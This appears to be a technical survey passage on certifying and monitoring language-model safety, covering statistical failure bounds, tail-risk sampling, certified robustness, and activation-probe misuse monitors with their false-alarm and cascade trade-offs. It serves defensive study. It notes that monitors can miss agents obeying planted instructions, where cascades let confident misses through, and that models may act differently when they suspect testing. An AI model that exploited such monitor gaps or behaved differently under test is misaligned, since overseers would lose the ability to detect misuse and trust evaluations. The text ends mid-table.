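Cryptographic proofs can also show that a model has the properties discussed in earlier sections. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose model predicts patients' risk from their symptoms. A buyer wants to know that a small change in the reported symptoms won't change the prediction, but the hospital can't publish the weights because they may reveal patient data. The hospital can prove this property, called local robustness, with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

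PANDA runs CROWN in the ordinary way and then proves that the resulting bounds are correct. CROWN has to search for good lines to enclose an activation function, but the proof only has to show that the chosen lines enclose it, which PANDA reduces to four inequalities for each neuron. For networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, the proof takes five minutes to produce and ten seconds to check. An earlier system for proving fairness could handle only about 100 parameters.

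Das, Baluta and colleagues (2026), in *Azkaban*, found that earlier protocols of this kind can accept a false certificate because of rounding in their coarse whole-number arithmetic. Azkaban computes intervals that remain correct under that arithmetic. It can prove robustness or fairness for feed-forward and convolutional networks. It handles much larger models than the best earlier fairness protocol, with proofs up to 100 times as fast.

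A robustness certificate of this kind applies to the committed weights, and a proof of inference can use the same commitment. The hospital could then show both that its network is robust near a patient's record and that this network produced the patient's score. For a language model, the certificate is harder to produce than the proof, because it would require useful bounds on a full transformer, which verifiers can't yet compute.

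## What can sampling guarantee, and how many runs does it take?

If a model completes $n$ independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The calculation uses only the results of the runs, so it works for a network of any size. But the bound covers only requests drawn the same way as the test requests, and a very low bound requires very many runs.

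### The 3/n bound

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests. The probability that it handles $n$ independently drawn requests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, the same formula that gave the chance of missing a fault with sampled cryptographic checks. If $p$ is 0.3% and $n$ is 1,000, this probability is about 5%, and a model with a higher failure rate would pass even less often. After 1,000 clean runs, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.3%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the general bound:

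$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 95% confidence level means that if many testers used this method on different models, at most 5% of them would report a bound that was too low.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval of 1934, a more general method that also handles tests with failures. For example, one failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound from 0.3% to 0.47%. The paper also computes a lower limit and splits the 5% chance of error between the two limits, so a test with no failures gives an upper bound of about $3.7/n$.

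Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many runs, whereas lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many. The table applies this to a service that receives 100 million requests a day.

| Runs without a failure | Bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
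| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Three million runs are about 43 minutes of this service's traffic, so the operator can probably run them. Judging the answers is harder, because a person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years. A program has to do it instead, and the bound leaves out any failures the program misses. If the program misses half of them, the true failure rate could be twice the stated figure.

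The tester also needs fresh requests for each new version of the model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 1,000 requests each, and each version has a true failure rate of 0.3%. The chance that at least one version has no failures is about 64%. The usual bound for that version would be misleading if the developer didn't report the other 19.

### Failures that a few samples miss

In many safety tests, a model gets each question only once. This can miss many harmful answers, because a language model that draws its tokens at random may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safety training. For each request, they compared one answer made of the most probable tokens with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

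| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal values, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each time the answer appears, it counts as only $1/1{,}000$ of a failure. In 500 samples it should appear about 50 times, and the estimate is

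$$\frac{50 \times 0.001}{500} = 0.0001,$$

which is the right rate. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the answer at all.

In experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it produces only an estimate, with no guaranteed upper bound. If the original model has a kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely shows, the estimate will usually be too low. Some estimates are as small as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is far too small for 10,000 ordinary samples to confirm.

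Rewording a request can greatly change the rate of harm. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in eight million for a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for one of 25 rewordings. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had more success predicting the worst case over many requests. They used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to include one with a high rate of harm. The predictions were close.

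Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful answers to a prompt and add up their exact probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the model's rate of harm for that prompt, because any harmful answers the search missed can only raise the rate. For the same reason, the bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. For a question about making an explosive, 1,000 tokens of ordinary sampling from Llama 3.2 3B showed only that the rate was between 0 and about 5%. With the same number of tokens, the search proved that the rate was at least four in ten million.

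### A certificate for a language model

A statistical certificate for a language model usually covers a population of prompts. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure. The tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws some independently, counts the acceptable responses, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of acceptable responses. Their programming language, also called Lumos, expresses such distributions as short programs. In one example, they certify that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gives safe driving advice at most 10% of the time when a car has to turn right in the rain.

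*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier from the University of Illinois that bounds the probability of a bad response to each prompt without sampling. The verifier applies branch and bound to the tree of possible responses. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.7 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.2, leaving 0.1 unexamined. The probability of an acceptable response must then lie between 0.7 and 0.8. At each step, the verifier examines the most probable unfinished response, so the interval usually narrows quickly at first. Sampling requires a full run for every response, and a repeated response adds no new information.

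Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three tasks:

- In the privacy task, the model sees five people's names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, and then another person's name. A response fails if it contains one of 3,294 real addresses.
- In the code task, the model completes a line of C or C++, and a response fails if it matches a rule for insecure code.
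- In the toxicity task, the model continues a provocative text, and a separate classifier judges the result.

The evaluation combined each of 32 to 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, then drew 300 combinations per task at random. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the total probability of unacceptable responses is more than 10%, and as safe if it proves that the total is at most 10%. If BEAVER proves neither, the prompt is left undecided.

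| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The last step extends these counts to the whole population of prompts. Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 155 of the 300 code prompts, or 52%, so with 95% confidence it is risky on at least 46% of the population. This lower bound is at least 27% for each of the other models on code, and at least 42% for every model on privacy. On toxicity, it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to about 90% for Gemma-3-12B. Raising the confidence to 99% lowers these bounds by only one or two percentage points.

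Verifying one prompt takes about two minutes, and a single graphics card (two for the largest model) can finish all 300 in under 25 minutes by working on many at once. This is quick enough to repeat for every new version of a model. But the responses are at most 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the others, and the number of branches grows quickly with length. The label "safe" also allows up to one bad response in ten. An operator with 100 million requests a day would need a far stricter threshold, and BEAVER would have to examine nearly all of the response probability to prove a prompt safe under it.

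Certificates weaken further over a conversation. If a certificate guarantees only that each turn is safe with at least 99% probability, whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that every turn is safe falls to $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, over 20 turns and to 37% over 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar stages of a conversation and bounding the changes between them. The six models it tested were safer than its bounds guaranteed.

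### RoMA

The same idea applies to a single input. Levy and colleagues use a method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to estimate the share of small changes to that input that leave the answer the same.

RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the network on each and records the score of the runner-up class. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, it applies a standard transformation and checks again. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the runner-up's score would be high enough that the original answer could change.

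The curve allows much stronger claims than counting. Suppose the runner-up's score averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the answer is at risk if that score exceeds 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion according to the curve. Counting alone, a test of 1,000 copies with no failures would give a bound of 0.3%. The stronger claim depends entirely on the assumption that the curve is right far beyond the data, which 1,000 copies cannot test.

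Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, a formal method that divides the input region into pieces until it can measure the share exactly.

| Network | Exact share | RoMA's estimate | Exact Count's time | RoMA's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 79.12% | 79.24% | 794 s | 487 s |
| Model_2_56 | 44.56% | 45.56% | 374 s | 458 s |
| Model_2_68 | 31.80% | 32.06% | 211 s | 466 s |
| Model_5_09 | 89.40% | 90.36% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
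| Model_5_50 | 49.67% | 49.52% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| Model_5_95 | 4.65% | 4.59% | 3,561 s | 444 s |
| Model_10_76 | unfinished | 22.78% | over 24 h | 465 s |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | unfinished | 97.21–99.18% | over 24 h | 616–915 s |

On the six small networks that Exact Count finished, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact results. RoMA was slower than Exact Count on two of them, but its running time hardly changed as the networks grew. It took minutes on networks where Exact Count failed after 24 hours.

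This is good evidence that RoMA measures common failures accurately. But in each of the six networks, at least 10% of the altered inputs violated the property. At rates like that, counting the failures in about 10,000 random copies would usually be accurate to within a percentage point too. The comparison doesn't test the curve on rare failures, where an operator would most need it.

Levy and colleagues also applied RoMA to two 110-million-parameter versions of BERT that classify sentences as positive or negative. They made up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 sentences by swapping words for similar ones. On average, one model still classified 97.18% of the variants correctly, and the other 96.60%. The scores followed a normal distribution for about 82% of the sentences in the first model and 75% in the second, so the guarantee does not cover the rest.

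Another test replaced single characters to imitate typing errors, and the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates for the two models were 94.44% and 93.94%. There are few enough single-character typos to test them all, and doing so gave 94.61% and 93.84%. The estimates were accurate, but the theory did not guarantee that they would be.

A later version of the paper presents RoMA as a monitor that could run while a model is in use. The word-swapping test took up to 36 minutes for the 1,821 sentences, or about 1.2 seconds each on one graphics card. A hospital that classifies a few hundred reports a day could easily run the test on each one. Testing 100 million requests a day would require about 1,400 such cards, even for this small classifier. A chatbot would have to write up to 1,000 extra answers for every answer it gave, and RoMA would also need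 some way to turn free text into class scores. The method is much better suited to testing before release than to heavy live traffic, for which operators are more likely to use scores from a single pass.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose RoMA as a basis for regulation. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and the disturbances to consider, and the developer would test the system against them. This would improve on rules that demand safety without specifying a maximum failure rate. If the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores are, and marking everything outside that range as uncertified.

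Their example is a car's emergency braking system, with a target from aviation of one failure in a billion hours. They say that a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, lets the developer calculate the number of samples in advance, but they don't give the number. For the average of $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, the inequality gives

$$P(\text{error} \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With an error of $10^{-9}$ and 99% confidence, $n$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. If the test found no failures, simple counting would need 4.6 billion images. A program could run that many, but only if enough realistic images exist. Levy and Perl describe the example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real braking system.

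### Random changes and chosen ones

Levy and Perl also state that RoMA applies to random faults and not to deliberate attacks. If 97.18% of altered sentences keep the right answer, as in the BERT results, about one in 35 does not, so someone who wants a wrong answer can expect to find one after a few dozen attempts. Even a failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against a script that tries millions of inputs. An attacker who has the weights may find a wrong answer much sooner by following the network's gradients.

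Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2019, uses sampling to give a guarantee against chosen changes. It replaces the classifier with a vote. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Suppose the network chooses the winning class with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. The vote then stays the same for every image within a distance of

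$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal curve has a share $p$ of its area to the left.

The guarantee holds because moving the image slightly only shifts the distribution of its noisy copies, and the old and new distributions largely overlap. In the worst case, a shift of $d$ lowers the winning class's probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$. An attacker cannot control the noise because the program adds it after the attacker has chosen the image.

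For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $p$ is 0.9, then $R$ is 0.32. $R$ is a straight-line distance, so on an MNIST image the attacker could change one pixel by 0.32 or every pixel by about three shades out of 256.

The program has to estimate $p$ from samples, which determines the number of passes. For 99.9% confidence, the table gives the best case, in which every noisy copy gets the same class.

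| Passes per input | Lower bound on $p$ | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5$\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.5$\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.2$\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.8$\sigma$ |

Certifying every answer would therefore take at least hundreds of passes per request. That is comparable to formal proofs on some small image classifiers, which take as much time as thousands of passes, but the number of passes for smoothing doesn't grow with the size of the network. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the operator has to deploy the vote instead of the original network. More noise protects a larger region but makes the images harder to classify.

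Text needs a different kind of noise, such as deleting words at random. Suppose each copy keeps five of a message's 20 words, and 80% of the copies get the same class. An attacker who replaces one word affects only the 25% of copies that contain it, so at least 55% still vote for the original class. If the attacker replaces two words, 45% of the copies contain at least one of them, and the guarantee fails. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, criticises existing methods for language models because their guarantees are loose. Those methods delete words or use simple ways of cleaning up the altered text. All these methods need answers that the program can count as votes, such as "spam" or "not spam". Two paragraphs of free text rarely match word for word, so a chatbot would need another model to decide which answers agree.

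### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs only one pass per request. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer.

A bank could apply conformal prediction to its digit classifier as follows. It collects 99 cheque images whose digits it knows and gives each a score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct digit. A higher score means a worse prediction. The bank sorts the scores and uses the 90th lowest as a threshold. For each new image, the program scores every possible digit in the same way and returns the set of digits whose scores are no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct digit is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the order. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that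 this score is among the lowest 90 and the set contains the correct digit.

The 90% is an average over new images and over the bank's choice of the 99 examples, so it is not a guarantee for any particular image or group of customers. Suppose 90% of cheques have clear handwriting, and the set contains the right digit for 99% of those but only 9% of the rest. The overall figure is still 90%, even though the set usually misses the right digit for customers with unclear handwriting. The set can also be large. A set of all ten digits always includes the right one but doesn't help the bank.

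A language model cannot list every acceptable answer to an open question, so researchers often use a related method, conformal risk control, which adjusts a setting, such as the confidence below which the model declines to answer, until the error rate is provably below a target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) finds that this rarely succeeds when the target is strict. With one standard bound, 47 of the 51 certificates for strict targets were for one task, producing structured output in JSON. Question answering, classification and finding names in text got almost none at error targets of 10% or lower.

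### When the tests do not resemble real use

All these guarantees about new requests assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a case where this assumption fails. In its experiments, a model states how confident it is and answers only if that confidence is above a threshold. The thresholds were meant to keep the error rate below 20% on ARC, a set of school science questions, but they gave very different results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

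| Model | TruthfulQA questions answered | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Llama3.1-8B was wrong on half of the questions it answered rather than declined, although its threshold was meant to limit errors to one in five. A school that set the threshold using science questions and then let pupils ask the model anything would get no warning that the error rate had risen.

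An operator can reduce this problem by drawing test requests at random from recent traffic, if privacy rules allow it. But users change what they ask, and attackers look for requests that have never appeared in the logs. The requests also need to be independent. A thousand prompts made from ten templates may amount to little more than ten independent tests, in which case the $3/n$ bound is closer to 30% than to 0.3%.

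Even when the requests are identical, a model may behave differently in real use than in tests if it acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models often suspect this.

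## What do cheap diagnostics measure, and how reliable are they?

A cheap diagnostic measures something that tends to accompany a failure, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, or internal activity that resembles its response to harmful requests. The best ones add about 1% to the cost of running a language model and catch most of the misuse in their developers' tests. They provide no guarantee about any single answer, and when failures are rare, nearly all their alarms can be false.

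### What a check on live traffic can cost

Generating every answer twice to compare the results would roughly double an operator's bill. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra cost of having a second model read each exchange at up to 100% if that model is about as capable as the first. Anthropic's first filters of this kind added 23.7% to computing costs, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The check also has to finish before the text reaches the user or, if the model is acting as an agent, before a command runs.

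For most requests, this allows only a small fraction of a pass per token, or at most a few extra passes per answer. The obvious way to save compute is to reuse numbers that the forward pass has already produced: the token probabilities, the attention weights, and the activations (the internal vectors at each layer). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple score that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. This score takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

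### Entropy, perplexity and repeated answers

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.39, and three equal probabilities give 1.10. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text of $n$ tokens is to the model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t\Bigr),$$

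where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options at every step.

Both numbers measure uncertainty about wording, which is only loosely related to uncertainty about facts. A model that can correctly name the capital of Australia may still split its probability between starting the answer with "Canberra" and starting it with "The". It can also put nearly all its probability on a common mistake.

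Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with the first problem. The program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven out of ten answers are Canberra, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It is zero if all ten are Canberra in different words, and also if all ten are Sydney, which is wrong.

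Generating ten answers takes ten times as much compute as generating one, even before comparing their meanings, so the method suits occasional important questions better than all of a service's traffic. The ten answers come from the model's own distribution, like the samples behind a statistical certificate. Agreement among them bounds how often the model would give a different answer, but not how often it is wrong.

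### Attention as a graph

Attention weights show which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) tests whether the overall pattern of these weights can distinguish valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones. The model reads a finished proof in one pass, and a program treats the tokens as points in a network, with links whose strength depends on attention.

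Suppose there are three tokens. The second gives 40% of its attention to the first, and the third gives 40% to the second and none to the first. The rest of each token's attention goes to itself. Attention runs one way, so the program averages the two directions and gets a link of strength 0.2 between the first and second tokens and another between the second and third. (With several attention heads, it also averages over the heads.) It then builds a matrix called the Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the link strengths and $D$ holds each token's total on the diagonal:

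$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 & 0 \\ -0.2 & 0.4 & -0.2 \\ 0 & -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Each one corresponds to a pattern of values over the tokens. The pattern for 0 is constant, the one for 0.2 changes steadily from the first token to the last, and the one for 0.6 goes up and down. Any set of token values is a mixture of these patterns, and a pattern's energy is the square of its contribution.

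Noël derives four measures at each layer:

- The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue. It is zero if the network splits into unconnected parts, and higher values mean better connections.
- The high-frequency energy ratio is the share of energy in the patterns that vary fastest, by default the upper half.
- Spectral entropy applies the entropy formula to the shares of energy in the different patterns.
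- Smoothness is $1 - E/E_{\max}$. Here $E$ adds up the squared differences between linked tokens, weighted by the strength of their links, and $E_{\max}$ is the largest value it could have for token values of the same overall size.

Real tokens have vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but one number per token is enough to show how the measures behave.

| Measure | Token values 1, 2, 3 | Token values 1, 3, 2 |
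|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| High-frequency energy ratio | 0% | 10.7% |
| Spectral entropy | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smoothness | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The second set of values differs more between linked tokens, so it has more high-frequency energy and is less smooth. The Fiedler value is the same for both sets because it depends only on attention. Noël hypothesizes that valid reasoning produces well-connected networks in which linked tokens have similar vectors.

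The experiments used seven open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters: three Llama models, two Qwen models, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B. The proofs came from MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models wrote the 300 invalid ones. The classifier compares one measure at one layer with a threshold, so its accuracy depends on how Noël chose all three.

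| Method of choosing | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Tuned and measured on the same proofs | 85.9–95.6% |
| Nested cross-validation, which repeatedly tunes on some proofs and tests on others | 82.8–85.9% |
| Tuned on one part, tested once on a separate fifth | 73.6–83.5% |

Noël thinks a user could reach the highest range after calibrating on about 50 labelled proofs. Some calibration is essential, because the threshold for one Llama model was right only about half the time on other models.

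### Does the score track validity?

The labels are a weak point. Noël relabelled as valid 33 to 51 proofs per model that Lean had rejected but the score had classed as valid. Some of these changes are reasonable. For example, one proof correctly shows that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, but Lean ran out of time. However, two people audited 51 relabelled proofs and found seven that were incomplete, with output stating that the model had failed. Every correction also turned one of the score's apparent errors into a success. For Llama 3.2 1B, counting all 51 relabelled proofs as errors would lower the best accuracy from 95.6% to about 84%. Always answering "invalid" would match Lean's labels 66% of the time.

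Authorship is another problem because people wrote the valid proofs and models wrote the invalid ones, so a detector of human writing would do just as well. Noël tried to rule this out by comparing 16 relabelled model proofs with 16 faulty ones. Only the Fiedler value clearly separated the two groups, and the comparison is partly circular because the method had already classed the relabelled proofs as valid.

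A better test used 40 human proofs damaged by deleting steps or swapping in the wrong lemma. On Llama 3.2 1B, the damage raised the average high-frequency ratio at the last layer from 0.331 to 0.378. The model-written invalid proofs averaged 0.450, so the damage accounts for only about 40% of the original gap. Authorship may explain much of the rest. Even the 40% may partly reflect how unusual a damaged proof is as input to the model.

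The strongest evidence for the score comes from proof search, where Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 proofs for each problem and each method picked one of them.

| Method of picking | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4% |
| Highest log-probability | 29.8% |
| Token entropy | 30.4% |
| High-frequency ratio | 34.2% |
| High-frequency ratio and log-probability combined | 37.1% |

The attention pattern therefore seems to carry some information that the token probabilities don't, though the gain is modest. The signal was much weaker on informal mathematics, where the score correctly classified 68.4% of a balanced set of 106 written solutions.

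The published formula for smoothness only allows values between 0 and 1, but some of the reported averages are negative and others exceed 1. Either the software computes something else or it makes substantial numerical errors.

The computation took 50 to 200 milliseconds per proof, compared with 1.5 to 3 seconds for inference. Computing all the eigenvalues takes time proportional to the cube of the text's length, although an approximation cut one 10,000-token calculation from 47 seconds to 0.8. Fast inference software avoids storing the full attention matrix, so a live service would have to change its software to use the method.

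### An exact property is easier to check

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, check a much narrower property, which is that no position in a model that writes text draws on later ones. A coding error can break this rule and make the model look better in tests, because the model then sees part of the text it is supposed to predict. Engineers often just inspect the attention mask, but information can also leak through other parts of the network.

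The test runs the model on two texts that differ only in the last token. At every layer, the vectors at all earlier positions should be exactly the same in both runs. If they aren't, the first layer where they differ shows where to look for the fault. The test took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds on an ordinary processor for a model with 135 million parameters, not counting loading time.

Kim and colleagues planted 192 faults in eight public models, and the test identified the faulty layer every time. Inspecting the masks found none of the faults. The unaltered models gave a difference of exactly zero. Comparing only the final outputs also detected all 192 faults, but it couldn't show which layer each was in.

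The test then found a real error in public code for two released models, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B. Both process text in chunks, and information leaked from later chunks into earlier ones. Correcting a few lines reduced the difference to zero. Kim and colleagues did not test the optimised code that production servers may use instead.

Even this test gave false passes. Three other models passed, but they had loaded in a broken state and gave the same output for every input, so they also passed when faults were planted in them. The first tests also used texts of only 48 tokens, too short to reveal the leak in the faulty models, whose chunks are 256 and 128 tokens long. Kim and colleagues now require a planted-fault test on each model and texts longer than its chunks.

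The test works well because the property has an exact definition and the correct result is zero, so nobody has to learn a threshold from examples. Two models showed tiny differences, which further tests traced to rounding. A clear leak is a genuine counterexample, but a clean result covers only the inputs tried. Harmful intent has no comparable definition, so detectors for it have to learn from labelled cases.

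### Activation probes in production

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless, so the score measures how much the model's internal state resembles its state on the harmful examples.

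Three companies published detailed results in 2026. Anthropic's system uses a linear probe to screen every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a separate classifier examines the suspicious ones. Google DeepMind's probes screen for requests to carry out cyberattacks. Reflection AI's probe for its model Beam also covers cyber misuse, but it monitors both the user's requests and the model's actions (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*).

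| System | Added cost | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, probe and classifier | about 1% more computation | one serious vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts | at most 0.05% of traffic |
| Google DeepMind, selected probe | under 1/10,000 of the cost of a language-model monitor | 58–98% of attacks, depending on type | 0.7–11.5% of harmless prompts, depending on type |
| Reflection AI, strict setting | 0.6–4.8% lower throughput | 80.2% of harmful sessions | 0.98% of harmless sessions |
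| Reflection AI, sensitive setting | 0.6–4.8% lower throughput | 94.1% of harmful sessions | 5.44% of harmless sessions |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would have refused during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, including any that deserved refusal. Reflection AI's lower cost figure applies only when a fifth graphics card is added to the four that run the model.

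Reflection AI's detection rates also depend on labels from a language model, so they measure the probe's agreement with that model. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe's false alarm rate was 0.09% at the strict setting and 0.56% at the sensitive one, far lower than in the main test. Many of the harmless sessions in the main test probably resemble misuse more closely than everyday programming does.

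### When the fault is rare

Suppose a diagnostic detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy requests, and one request in 10,000 has the fault. Among a million requests, 100 have the fault and the diagnostic catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%.$$

An operator who blocked every flagged request would wrongly turn away about 100 users for each real fault. At 100 million requests a day, the diagnostic would raise about a million alarms, far too many for people to review.

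The usual solution is a cascade, in which the diagnostic only decides which requests get a second check that takes more compute. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it flags about 98 of the 99 real faults and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About half of the remaining alarms are then real, and reviewers look at 198 cases per million requests instead of 10,098. The second check runs on only about 1% of requests, so even if it takes as much compute as generating the answer, it adds only about 1% to the total.

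Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system refuses 0.05% of traffic, which is fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe flags. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses some computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal.

The calculation depends heavily on the two checks making errors independently. If a harmless chemistry question triggers both, the second check won't remove the false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier ranked attack attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, which may explain why the probe and classifier worked well together. Kramár and colleagues use a probe to classify the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. At one setting, this cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth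 of the cost, although the error bars overlap. In every cascade, a fault that the first stage passes with high confidence never reaches the second.

### Setting the threshold

Researchers often summarise a diagnostic by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A diagnostic with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 6% of healthy cases score above every faulty case and the rest score below every faulty case. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of healthy cases misses every fault.

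Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors on AI agents that read text containing planted instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7–20% of cases. This was a small test on one model, and Gao doesn't conclude that probes fail in general. In two other settings, adding activations to a text-based monitor improved detection at low false-alarm rates.

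Setting a threshold also takes independent healthy examples. By the same formula as the $3/n$ bound, an operator needs at least 59 to be 95% confident that at most 5% of new healthy cases will exceed the threshold. Even then, the alarm may detect very little. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one.

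### New kinds of input and deliberate evasion

A threshold that works on one kind of input can fail on another. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short texts and then tested them on several kinds of request. The table compares a plain linear probe, which averages its score over the whole text, with the probe they selected and with a language model given instructions for the task.

| Result | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
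|---|---|---|---|
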